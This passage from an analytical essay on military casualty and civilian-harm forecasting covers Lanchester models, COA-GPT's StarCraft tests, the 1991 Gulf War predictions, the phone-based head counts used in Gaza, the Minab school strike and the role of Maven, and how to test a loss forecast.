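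Running a simulation more times reduces random error but doesn't correct errors in its rules. If 5 percent of 1,000 runs end in disaster, chance will usually move that figure by no more than about 1.4 percentage points, and 100,000 runs would cut this to about 0.14 percentage points. But if the rules wrongly make the enemy stand still, every run will repeat that error. Kuhn compared the simulations of his time with real operations and concluded that the simulations failed to reproduce important patterns in casualty rates.

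Simulations can still capture effects that an equation leaves out. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* also describes runs of MANA, a simple combat simulation, in which ranks of attackers advanced on 60 defenders. As in the historical battles, attacker casualties rose with the number of attackers.

The methods also draw on each other's results, so agreement between them can be weak evidence that their estimates are right. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) notes that real combat data are hard to get and that analysts commonly use output from detailed simulations instead. They can then use that output to estimate the effectiveness values in Lanchester's equations, so if the simulation exaggerates the power of artillery, the equations will too.

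US medical planners have a model learned from records, the Casualty Rate Estimation Tool, which forecasts how many soldiers will be wounded in an operation. *Forecasting Wounded-In-Action Casualty Rates for Ground Combat Operations*, by D'Souza, Zouris and colleagues, describes how the Naval Health Research Center rebuilt the forecasting method. The old version took its basic rates from only seven data points. For example, the second battle of Fallujah in 2004 represented all "heavy" fighting. The software then multiplied the basic rate by factors for region, terrain, climate and force size.

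The new version was trained on 291 operations between the Second World War and the war in Afghanistan. Its inputs include the size of the force, the length of the operation, the terrain, the climate, the type of enemy, and whether the force attacks or defends. It uses *ridge regression*, which gives each input a weight but pulls the weights towards zero to keep the formula from fitting quirks of the sample. The formula estimates the number of wounded per 1,000 soldiers per day. At a hypothetical rate of 2, a force of 4,000 would have 80 wounded in ten days.

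D'Souza and colleagues built and selected the model on 70 percent of the operations and tested it on the other 30 percent. It beat both the old version and Dupuy's method. But they divided the operations at random, so nearly every operation in the test came from a war that was also in the data used to build the model. The test therefore shows that the model can predict other operations in the same wars, which is easier than predicting operations in the next one. All its examples of an enemy nearly as strong as the United States come from the Second World War and Korea. The tool also has no data on forces smaller than 800 soldiers, so it would calculate the rate for the 600-soldier battalion in the river example as if the battalion had 800.

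The study also shows that a plausible rule can easily mislead. In the army's 1987 table, a division attacking a position loses twice the share of its strength that a defending division loses. In the battles between 1600 and 1973 that D'Souza and colleagues examined, attackers generally had lower casualty rates than defenders. Both may be right, since attackers often outnumber defenders and the same number of casualties is then a smaller percentage of the attacking force.

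### How the army tested COA-GPT

Goecks and Waytowich, who developed COA-GPT, tested whether the plans it generates win in a scenario called Operation TigerClaw, in which an armoured task force crosses a river and seizes an objective on the far side. They ran the scenario in StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game, after adjusting the game's units to resemble real ones. For example, a modified "siege tank" represented the M1A2 Abrams. The attackers had 16 units and the defenders had 17. The game's software controlled the defenders, who moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at anything within range, while their aircraft flew a set patrol.

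The test measured a total score and the number of units each side lost. The score rose by 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost or driven back across. For each version of COA-GPT, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and ran each ten times. They compared the results with those of other AI systems and of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

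Working from text alone and without human help, COA-GPT had a higher average total score than the other AI systems. After human feedback, its best version came within 3.4 percent of the human expert's average score. COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemy units as the other AI systems, but every version lost more friendly units than any of them, even after two rounds of feedback. The human expert lost the fewest.

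Under the scoring rule, a plan can score well and still lose many units. Losing a tank company subtracts 10 points and destroying an enemy one adds 10, so an even exchange leaves the score unchanged. A commander who can't replace the company would give its loss more weight. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that losses were high because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert and the other systems could issue new orders throughout. If so, the test may overstate the losses to expect when officers can adapt the plans.

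The 50 runs are also weaker evidence than they sound. The game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan turn out much alike, and the sample is closer to five plans than to 50 battles. The feedback was fixed in advance and quite specific, such as which unit should hold which bridge. Most important for a casualty forecast, the "casualties" were game units in one scenario against an enemy that didn't adapt. Nobody compared them with losses in a real battle or a field exercise, so the test doesn't show whether COA-GPT can predict deaths.

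The 2024 results may not apply to the current software either. The 2024 version ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and researchers can easily swap the software's components, according to the U.S. Army announcement of July 2026.

### Forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

The Gulf War was a rare public test of these methods. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and for months officials and outside analysts predicted the losses the United States would suffer in driving the Iraqis out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the best-known predictions. The institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) gives Dupuy's own figures, and its *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) gives the result.

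| Forecaster | Basis | US casualties | Killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon figures in the press, September 1990 | Computer war games, according to the press | 20,000–30,000 | not given |
| Barry Posen, political scientist, November | Loss rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
| Central Command medical staff, December | not given | 20,000 | 7,000 |
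| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution, December | Combat model | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Trevor Dupuy, January 1991, plans with a ground attack | Historical combat model | 1,451–16,645 | 564–2,068, before his error margin |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist, January | Judgement of both armies' quality | not given | under 1,000 |
| **Result** | | **about 615** | **148** |

Every casualty range in the table was too high. The largest miss came in mid-February 1991, when army personnel planners still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days of ground combat. The ground war lasted 100 hours and caused 519 American casualties, according to Anderson, so the forecast was about 38 times too high. The computer model that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, ran daily was no better, with one scenario giving 10,000 killed and 35,000 wounded. Schwarzkopf himself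 expected 5,000 to 10,000 casualties, which was still far too many but much closer than the model's figures.

Mearsheimer, who used no model, correctly predicted "fewer than 1,000" deaths. That range includes anything from a few deaths to several times the true number, so he was less likely to be wrong than someone who gave a narrow range.

Dupuy's record is harder to judge because he made separate forecasts for five plans. He expected them to be accurate to within 50 percent. His lowest forecast, 380 to 630 casualties, included the actual total, but it was for an air campaign with no ground attack. For every plan with a ground attack, the actual total was less than half of his lowest figure. Anderson nevertheless treats Dupuy as a success. He scales a forecast of 3,337 casualties for a war of 30 to 42 days down to the five days of the real ground war and gets 540, which is only 4 percent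 too high. Nobody could have made that adjustment beforehand, because it uses the actual length of the war. The Dupuy Institute also claims that it predicted the war's casualty rates "correctly", although it acknowledges in its own assessment that the forecasts were too high. Even so, 3,337 was much closer to the actual total than the 20,000 forecast by the army's planners.

A 4 percent error is also smaller than the disagreement between sources about the actual casualties. Los Angeles Times (1991) put the American dead in the ground war at 79, while Anderson gives 102. For the whole war, a later Los Angeles Times (1991) article reported 357 wounded, while The Dupuy Institute cites 467. The number of combat deaths is more certain, at 147 or 148.

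Part of the error came from the inputs. Dupuy assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops against 435,000 on the American-led side. The US Air Force later calculated that only about 336,000 Iraqi soldiers had been in or near Kuwait in January. Desertion and bombing left perhaps 200,000 to 220,000 to face about 540,000 coalition troops in the ground attack. But even with 540,000 against 210,000 and equal effectiveness, Lanchester's square law still predicts that the coalition would lose about 42,500 soldiers. The large gap between that figure and the actual losses must come from other factors, such as surprise, the quality of the two armies and, above all, the many Iraqis who didn't fight.

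Epstein blamed that last point when The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991) asked him about his forecast. "If war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply," he said. This is a fair defence of his equations but a poor one of the forecast, because a commander wants to know what losses to expect from an attack, and those depend partly on whether the enemy collapses. If a model leaves out that possibility, the forecast should state that it applies only if the enemy resists.

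The early official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a single US Army corps, together with Marines. Partly because of the feared casualties, the administration approved a flanking attack with two corps instead. If a commander changes the plan because of a forecast, the forecast can no longer be proved right or wrong, so it would be unfair to count those early estimates as simple errors. This doesn't apply to the February estimate of 20,000, which was made when the new plan was in place.

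Other forecasts may not have been sincere. Edward Luttwak, a defence analyst, had told the Senate that thousands would die in a ground invasion. He later admitted to The Seattle Times that he had been arguing for air power, and explained that people who argue for a policy offer a forecast only if it helps their case.

Overestimates had drawbacks too. Anderson reports that the Army Reserve called up all 24 of its augmentation hospitals, in full or in part, to prepare 10,000 beds. Medical planners may reasonably prefer an overestimate to having too few beds. But anyone who deliberately adds a safety margin should say how large it is, or the next officer may add another.

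### Which of the wounded will live

A casualty forecast doesn't show how many of the wounded will die. Doctors have formulas that estimate each patient's chance of survival, and *Comparison of the predictive performance of the BIG, TRISS, and PS09 score* tested three of them on adults. BIG uses two blood tests, for acidity and clotting, and a score for how conscious the patient is. TRISS uses injury severity, injury type, age and a score for vital signs. PS09 uses injury severity, age, consciousness and other facts, such as the patient's sex and whether doctors have inserted a breathing tube.

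The researchers pooled records from several countries, including some from the US military's register of soldiers and civilians admitted to its hospitals in Iraq and Afghanistan. The BIG score was originally for children, so applying it unchanged to adults was a demanding test. The researchers also checked it separately on blunt injuries and on penetrating ones, such as gunshot wounds. This matters because a score that works for car crashes may fail on a battlefield.

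A planner needs at least two error rates to judge such a model. In an invented example, 1,000 wounded soldiers reach hospital and 50 of them die. A model flags 80 as likely to die, and 40 of those do. It has missed 10 of the 50 deaths, or 20 percent, and raised a false alarm for 40 of the 950 survivors, or about 4 percent. Its overall accuracy is 95 percent. A model that predicted survival for everyone would also be 95 percent accurate, but it would be useless because it would miss every death.

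A hospital register is also limited because it contains only people who reached the hospital. It can't show a wounded soldier's chances of survival when no helicopter can land. If a planner applies survival rates from Iraq and Afghanistan to a war in which the enemy can shoot down the helicopters, the forecast of deaths will be too low. US Army researchers have started to use evidence from the larger war in Ukraine. *Modeling Casualty Categories in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, an AMSUS conference presentation, covers models based on what it calls limited data from that war.

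Newer systems use machine learning, and they face similar problems with data. *Triage in major incidents* describes tools that sort patients by how urgently they need treatment, which is a different task from predicting survival. Researchers tested them on the British military's records from 2002 to 2016. The records had little information from before patients reached hospital, so the researchers used the first readings taken there. A medic at the scene would have earlier and probably rougher readings. The records also lacked treatment times, so the researchers had to assume that everything done at a field hospital happened within four hours.

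### Surviving one sortie after another

Aircrews face a different calculation because they take the same risk repeatedly. If each *sortie* (one flight by one aircraft) carries a 1 percent risk of loss, the chance of surviving 20 sorties is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent. At a 2 percent risk, it is about 67 percent. If 100 aircraft each set out to fly 20 sorties, planners should expect to lose about 18 of them at a 1 percent risk and 33 at a 2 percent risk.

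A difference of one percentage point in the risk of loss per sortie is hard to detect in advance. Even if the risk were 3 percent, a squadron would have about a 5 percent chance of flying 100 sorties without a loss. At that risk, only about 54 percent of its aircraft would survive 20 sorties each.

The multiplication also assumes that the risk is the same on every sortie and doesn't depend on earlier ones. This assumption fails if the enemy learns the route. If the risk per sortie is 1 percent for the first ten sorties and 3 percent for the next ten, the chance of surviving all twenty is 67 percent, compared with 82 percent if the risk stays at 1 percent.

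Dangers shared by the whole force do more harm than separate risks to each aircraft, because the average conceals them. Suppose there is an even chance that the enemy has a new missile. If the enemy has it, every sortie carries a 2 percent risk of loss, and if not, none carries any. The average risk is 1 percent, and an aircraft's chance of surviving 20 sorties is about 83 percent, close to the 82 percent it would have if every sortie carried a 1 percent risk. But the squadron will lose either no aircraft or about a third of them. A commander who hears "82 percent" will probably expect steady losses and plan replacements accordingly.

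This arithmetic helps in judging Lieutenant General Conley's claim, which Seck reported, that an AI tool "saved a lot of aircraft" over Iran. The tool could plausibly help because it spares crews a wait of 20 to 30 minutes for intelligence. An aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in that time, far enough to come within range of a missile launcher that analysts already know about.

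But nobody can count saved aircraft directly. The number saved is the number that would have been lost without the tool minus the number actually lost, so it always contains a forecast. The claim therefore depends on the risk of loss without the tool, which Conley didn't state. In an invented example, crews flew 2,000 sorties with the tool and lost 12 aircraft. If the risk per sortie without it had been 1 percent, the tool saved 8 aircraft. If the risk had been 2 percent, it saved 28, and if it had been 0.6 percent, it saved none.

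Seck writes that by mid-May, Iranian fire had brought down an F-15E and an A-10 and had reportedly destroyed about 24 Reaper drones. Without the number of sorties, nobody can calculate a loss rate. Friendly fire destroyed three more F-15s over Kuwait, but a tool that warns crews about Iranian threats would not have been designed to prevent that.

Seck's report does not compare flights with and without the tool. A before-and-after comparison would be difficult because, according to Conley, the team began using the tool on the first day. Even if some crews had started later, their flights might have been safer because Iranian air defences had weakened in the meantime. A better test would compare similar flights on the same days, for instance when the data link worked and when it was down. The command could also count how often a crew changed course after a warning and analysts later confirmed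 a launcher on the original route. That count would be an upper limit on the losses avoided, because not every launcher fires and not every missile hits.

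## Estimating civilian deaths before a strike

Staff planning an air strike often don't know how many civilians are in the building, whereas a brigade forecasting its own losses at least knows how many soldiers it is sending. This problem recurred throughout the Israeli bombing of Gaza that began in October 2023. Staff may even be wrong about what the building is, an error that led to the American strike on the school in Minab in February 2026.

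### People, building and weapon

A collateral damage estimate combines the number of people present, the strength of the building and the effects of the weapon. In the simplest version, planners sort the civilians near a target into groups, multiply the size of each group by the chance that the strike kills any one member, and add up the results.

In an invented example, 12 civilians are in an apartment block and 30 are in the street outside. A large bomb that brings down the building gives each person inside an 80 percent chance of dying and each person outside a 5 percent chance. The estimate is 12 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.05, or about 11 deaths. With a smaller bomb that wrecks only the top floor, the chances might be 30 percent and 1 percent, and the estimate falls to about 4.

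Weapons tests and engineering can improve the percentages, but tests on other buildings don't reveal how many people will be in the target building when the bomb hits. An error in that head count produces a proportional error in the estimated deaths. If 48 people are in the block instead of 12, the large bomb will kill about 40 people, however well the planners understand blast.

Planners can lower the estimate by changing the attack. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2025) list several ways to do this, including changing the timing or the angle of attack and using a fuse that sets off the bomb underground, where the soil traps part of the blast. Warning people first can save more lives than any of these. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials,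 describes two attacks on the same commander in the militant group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014, Israeli officers phoned two neighbours and the air force dropped a small projectile on his roof before bombing the house, and everyone got out. In October 2023, the air force dropped a one-ton bomb without warning on a house he was visiting, killing him, 20 relatives and at least one neighbour. Forces don't always give a warning because it can also let the target escape, as it did in 2014.

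### How a threshold decides who approves

If the civilian casualty threshold were five, a local commander could approve the smaller bomb in the example but would need a superior's approval for the larger one. Thresholds vary widely between wars. US forces reportedly used a threshold of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and of one in Afghanistan in 2009.

A strike that falls below the threshold can still be unlawful. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, so a strike expected to kill three civilians for a trivial gain could be illegal whatever the threshold. The threshold also applies to a point estimate regardless of how uncertain it is, so a building that almost certainly holds four people is treated the same as one that may hold none or 40.

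According to Kingsley, Israel had four levels of permitted risk: no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. The limit sometimes rose to five and only rarely to ten or more. On 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack on Israel began, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat.

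A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials described this as a cap. Michael Schmitt, a West Point professor whom the newspaper consulted, said mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. The leadership removed the limit two days later.

The IDF denies that it gave a general permission to endanger 20 civilians. It says its thresholds only determine which level of command must approve a strike, and that every commander must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive. Both descriptions may be accurate. If a rule lets an officer approve a strike expected to kill 20 civilians without asking a superior, no superior has the chance to object, even though the rule doesn't classify those deaths as acceptable.

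The IDF also says it never authorised a strike aimed only at a single Hamas commander that it expected to endanger more than 100 people. Kingsley reports that senior commanders approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each would endanger that many people. The IDF's denial covers only strikes aimed at a single commander, and it acknowledges attacking senior figures who were with other fighters at important military sites, "despite the possibility of multiple casualties".

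### Counting people by their phones

To apply any of these limits, officers first had to estimate how many civilians were nearby. At their most careful, they hacked the target's phone to hear who was around, or tried to trace the phones of everyone who had lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour. Officers often lacked time for this, especially when pursuing low-ranking militants. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that in those cases intelligence officers routinely relied on a much simpler model.

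The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It used signals received by phone towers to estimate how many phones were working in each sector, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. In simplified form:

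people in the building = prewar residents × share of the sector's people who remain

If half of a sector's people had left, the model would put five people in a building that used to house ten.

Each input could be wrong. Phones need electricity and a working network, and Gaza often lacked both. A model that assumes people have left when their phones go offline will count too few people during a power cut. Phone signals can also place a handset in the wrong neighbourhood, which can make the count too high or too low. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the method, adds that nobody outside the military knows whether the model allows for young children and others who don't carry phones. It also cites Human Rights Watch, which found data that the IDF had apparently put online by mistake. The population figures in that data matched a ten-year-old census, although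 more than a quarter of Gaza's people had been born since.

The estimate could also be out of date. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad. Seven hours had passed since officers last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

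### A correct average and a wrong building

The assumption that every building empties at the same rate would cause errors even with perfect phone data. In a hypothetical sector of 100 buildings, each with 40 prewar residents, suppose a quarter of the 4,000 people remain. A model given that exact figure would estimate ten people in every building, regardless of where people actually stayed.

The model would do well if each resident had decided independently whether to stay. About 98 percent of the buildings would hold between 4 and 16 people, and fewer than one in 5,000 would hold more than 20. But families leave or stay together, and people whose homes have become unsafe move in with relatives. Suppose the 1,000 who stayed have gathered in 25 buildings, with 40 people in each, and the other 75 buildings are empty. No building then holds ten people, although the average is still ten.

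Suppose a model estimates that a strike on any of 100 buildings would endanger ten civilians, when 25 of the buildings hold 40 people each and the rest are empty. If a strike needs a superior's approval only when the estimate exceeds 20, a local commander can approve a strike on any of the buildings, including the 25 full ones. Lowering the threshold to five would send all 100 decisions to a superior, who would see the same estimate for each. No threshold can separate the full buildings from the empty ones, because the model gives them all the same number. A drone operator who sees people going in and out of a building would learn more about it than the model can provide.

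The predicted total can also be too low, because forces don't choose targets at random. If a force strikes 20 of these buildings and kills everyone inside, the model predicts 200 deaths. That is about right for buildings picked at random, since on average five of them will be occupied, with 40 people in each. But if the force picks each building because a militant is at home with his family, all 20 are occupied and the strikes kill 800 people. The simple formula ignores the fact that the target's presence is evidence that the building hasn't emptied.

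A strike on the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023 may be an example. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel, and it hit a three-storey house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that dozens of relatives had since moved in and that 52 people were in the house. By their count, at least 42 died. Most of the neighbourhood had left, so the formula would have suggested only a handful of people were there. Even if nobody had left, it would have given 16, because it doesn't account for people sheltering in a particular house unless the whole sector has filled up. The military's actual estimate for this strike isn't public, so the case shows a flaw in the method, but not what the officers believed.

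### Lavender and the Gospel

The phone-based model is a statistical formula, and Kingsley doesn't describe it as AI. The two Israeli systems that commentators most often associate with AI, Lavender and the Gospel, instead helped officers decide whom and what to attack.

Lavender was the code name of a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. The Gospel was one of several computing systems that automatically compared information from phone conversations, satellite images and phone signals. In one common method, software checked whether a phone was near its owner's listed address. If it was, the system flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them to find out whether he was the wanted man.

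Officers in some units seem to have checked more than those in others. Some units accepted a person as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, according to three officers, a listing in Lavender was enough. Six officers said the databases sometimes contained outdated information. The IDF says that human analysts always identify the targets, that it knows of no case in which a listing sufficed, and that such a case would break its rules. It also points out that three anonymous interviewees out of more than 100 made the claim, and that the newspaper didn't present it as a general practice. The small number of accounts does limit the evidence, but three officers could still describe something that happened many times.

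These systems affect the civilian estimate in two ways. A civilian wrongly listed as a militant is not counted as a civilian, and everyone who lives with him comes within the strike area. Matching phones to home addresses also tends to locate people at home, where their families are, so the sector average is least suitable for the buildings it is meant to assess.

### The dispute over statistical estimates

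The IDF calls the published picture of its method "partial and flawed". It says that it uses all reasonably available information and adds precautions such as visual surveillance when it can. It also says its methods have had "high accuracy rates", but gives no figures. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead, even when it reviewed a strike. The IDF could have tested its head counts in other ways, for instance against drone footage taken before attacks, but it has published no such test, so there is no public evidence for its claim of accuracy.

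Two American officials said that, from November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model led to catastrophically imprecise assessments. Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues in November and December to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians. According to internal assessments, little or nothing happened in response for at least several weeks.

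Militaries have a legal duty to take feasible precautions, including verifying a target as far as feasible before attacking it. An article in Just Security argues that Israel breached this duty by not collecting information it could have obtained and by ignoring warnings about the model. The article cites an Israeli inquiry into the 2002 killing of the Hamas leader Salah Shehade, in which 14 bystanders also died. The inquiry concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had devoted enough resources to examining the expected harm to civilians.

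In Israel's defence, the law judges a commander on the information reasonably available when he decides, and a rough estimate may be better than none. The IDF accepts that officers sometimes lacked the time or resources for better checks, but says this was not a violation. A Just Security article questions whether such checks were so often impossible. Gaza is about 25 miles long, drones watched it around the clock, and according to the article, the IDF could observe any building there within minutes.

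The two sides disagree most about who is responsible for the shortage of time. The IDF maintains that Israel had to strike thousands of targets quickly, which would have left officers unable to spend an hour examining each building. But the military set that pace itself, firing nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks. The argument from urgency is much stronger for 7 October, when Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, than for mid-November, when the air force missed the money changer and hit the Malaka house.

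Just Security accepts a role for statistics. It cites the Allied mathematicians who, in the Second World War, used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Spies had estimated 1,400, and German records later showed 245. This example supports statistical methods in general more than it supports this one. The mathematicians wanted a total, so small errors about individual tanks didn't matter. Phones may also measure a sector's total population reasonably well, but planning a strike on one building requires an estimate of how many people are inside it. The article recommends combining the statistical estimate with surveillance of the building, and correcting the formula with counts made after strikes.

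### The school in Minab

The strike at Minab relied on a wrong premise about the building. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school there. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

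The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's military. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

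No published account gives an estimate of civilian deaths for this strike or indicates whether planners made one. If they did, the wrong label would have made it unreliable, because someone who believes that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard will assume that the people inside are fighters or staff, and may put the number of civilians at or near zero. A better blast model would not have helped, and neither would an accurate count of the people inside, unless it had shown that most of them were children. A limit on estimated civilian deaths wouldn't have stopped the strike either, because an estimate near zero falls below almost any limit.

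Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation and spoke to Bloomberg. They said several smaller failures had combined. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to check each target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work to limit civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and the one at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, and the officials couldn't say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

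According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, which were already visible in 2018. The images may have been older than reported, or the people who looked at them may have missed these features.

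In October 2026, Pentagon officials intended to withhold their report on the Iran school strike until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. United Nations investigators, who have published their own report, found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

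### Whether AI played a role at Minab

No public evidence shows that an AI system mistook the school for a military site or decided to attack it. The false label was years old and came from a database that people maintained. The New Indian Express also notes that the reporting doesn't show that AI made the decision independently.

There is evidence for a lesser role. Officials involved in the investigation said that staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and that the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on it and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data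 and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The officials' account doesn't specify which part of Maven put the school on the list. Maven includes both AI and ordinary software that stores, sorts and displays records, and a person could have used the ordinary software to rank the site by hand. Reports also differ on what Claude, the language model in Maven, did in the campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither report connects Claude to the school.

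Another anonymous account complicates the claim that staff trusted the software too much. Three sources told CNN, as reported by The New Arab, that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If so, the software flagged the problem and staff overrode it, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. The two accounts may concern different platforms or people. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, outsiders can't tell how much of the failure came from trust in the software and how much from haste.

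### The case for better data and AI

In an early report on Minab, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) concluded that more AI might have saved the school. He cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts who build target lists. He pointed out that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and that software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel, which could have revealed the change at the site. But his sources said that reviewers normally requested this comparison only after noticing something odd.

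Palantir has since tried to close that gap. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, and that it has already found some anomalies. This is the most direct evidence that AI can prevent such errors, but it is weak. It comes from one anonymous person, who didn't say how many anomalies Maven found, how many were real errors or how many errors it missed.

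Planners can also get better information without AI. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Their judgement is informed, but nobody has measured the effect.

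For Gaza, the most promising use of AI would be to replace the sector average with evidence about each building. Software could search drone footage for people, laundry or parked cars and flag which houses look full and which look empty. It could also show an officer that the last check was seven hours ago. In the invented sector, an estimate close to 0 or 40 would replace the average of ten, and the threshold could then separate empty houses from full ones. No published account shows that Israel or the United States has tested such a system against the number of people actually found in buildings.

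AI could make targeting more accurate and still be accompanied by more civilian deaths if it also made strikes faster. In a hypothetical example, a force that attacks 300 targets a day and wrongly identifies 2 percent of them makes six errors a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the force attack 1,000 targets a day, the force makes ten. Albergotti, who expects automation to make fewer mistakes, acknowledges the same danger. To judge whether AI reduces civilian deaths, an analyst would need to know the error rate, the number of strikes, and whether the additional strikes replaced other attacks or added to them.

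The Pentagon could test the new checks by giving the software its target files as they stood on 27 February 2026, without the later corrections, and seeing whether it flags the school. It should also count the other sites flagged. Analysts could recheck a list of 20 sites in a day, but a staff under orders to strike 1,000 targets would probably ignore a list of 600, as CNN's sources say people ignored the earlier alerts.

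## Testing a forecast and comparing plans by their predicted losses

A staff usually has to decide how far to trust a loss forecast before the battle shows whether it was right. Five checks help, listed roughly in order of effort: comparing the forecast with the base rate, varying the inputs, obtaining an independent estimate, asking whether the case resembles the data behind the model, and reviewing how accurate the model's past forecasts were. Even forecasts that pass these checks can mislead a commander who uses them to pick the plan with the lowest predicted losses out of many, because choosing the lowest number introduces another error.

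### Checks before the battle

Suppose the software gives a brigade a 3 percent chance of losing more than 100 soldiers in a river crossing, but the base rate is 15 percent, as in the earlier hypothetical example of 40 crossings. The software may be right, but someone should be able to explain what makes this crossing five times safer than usual, such as thick fog or an enemy short of shells. If nobody can, 15 percent is the better guess.

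The base rate is rough too. Forty cases are compatible with a long-run rate from about 6 to 30 percent, and the figure depends on which cases are treated as comparable. If 12 of the 40 crossings took place under artillery fire and 4 of those went badly, the rate for a crossing under fire is 33 percent. Still, people who build AI forecasting systems seem to find base rates worth calculating. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from the forecasting website Metaculus, describes a survey of competitors in a tournament for AI systems in autumn 2025. Of the top 15 prizewinners, 40 percent calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7 percent of the lower half of the winners. The top prizewinners may also have done other things better.

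The operator can then change one input at a time and see whether the ranking of the plans changes. Suppose 20 people would die crossing at the bridges against one enemy battery and 60 against two, while 30 would die crossing at the ford in either case. If p is the chance of a second battery, the average number of deaths at the bridges is 20 + 40p, which is more than 30 once p exceeds 25 percent. The intelligence officer therefore only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 25 percent. The operator should also try several unfavorable inputs together, because a late start may do no harm by itself but a great deal if it leaves the boats in daylight under the fire of two batteries.

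An independent estimate is most useful when it comes from different data and a different method, so asking a second language model is a weak check. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting market on world events. On the more recent questions, the models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.62, so they tended to do badly on the same events. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome increases every sensible forecaster's error, but the Claude models in the study also converged on similar cautious answers. Correlated errors make averaging less useful. If two casualty estimates each have a typical error of 10 and the errors are independent, averaging the estimates cuts the typical error to about 7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.62, it falls only to 9.

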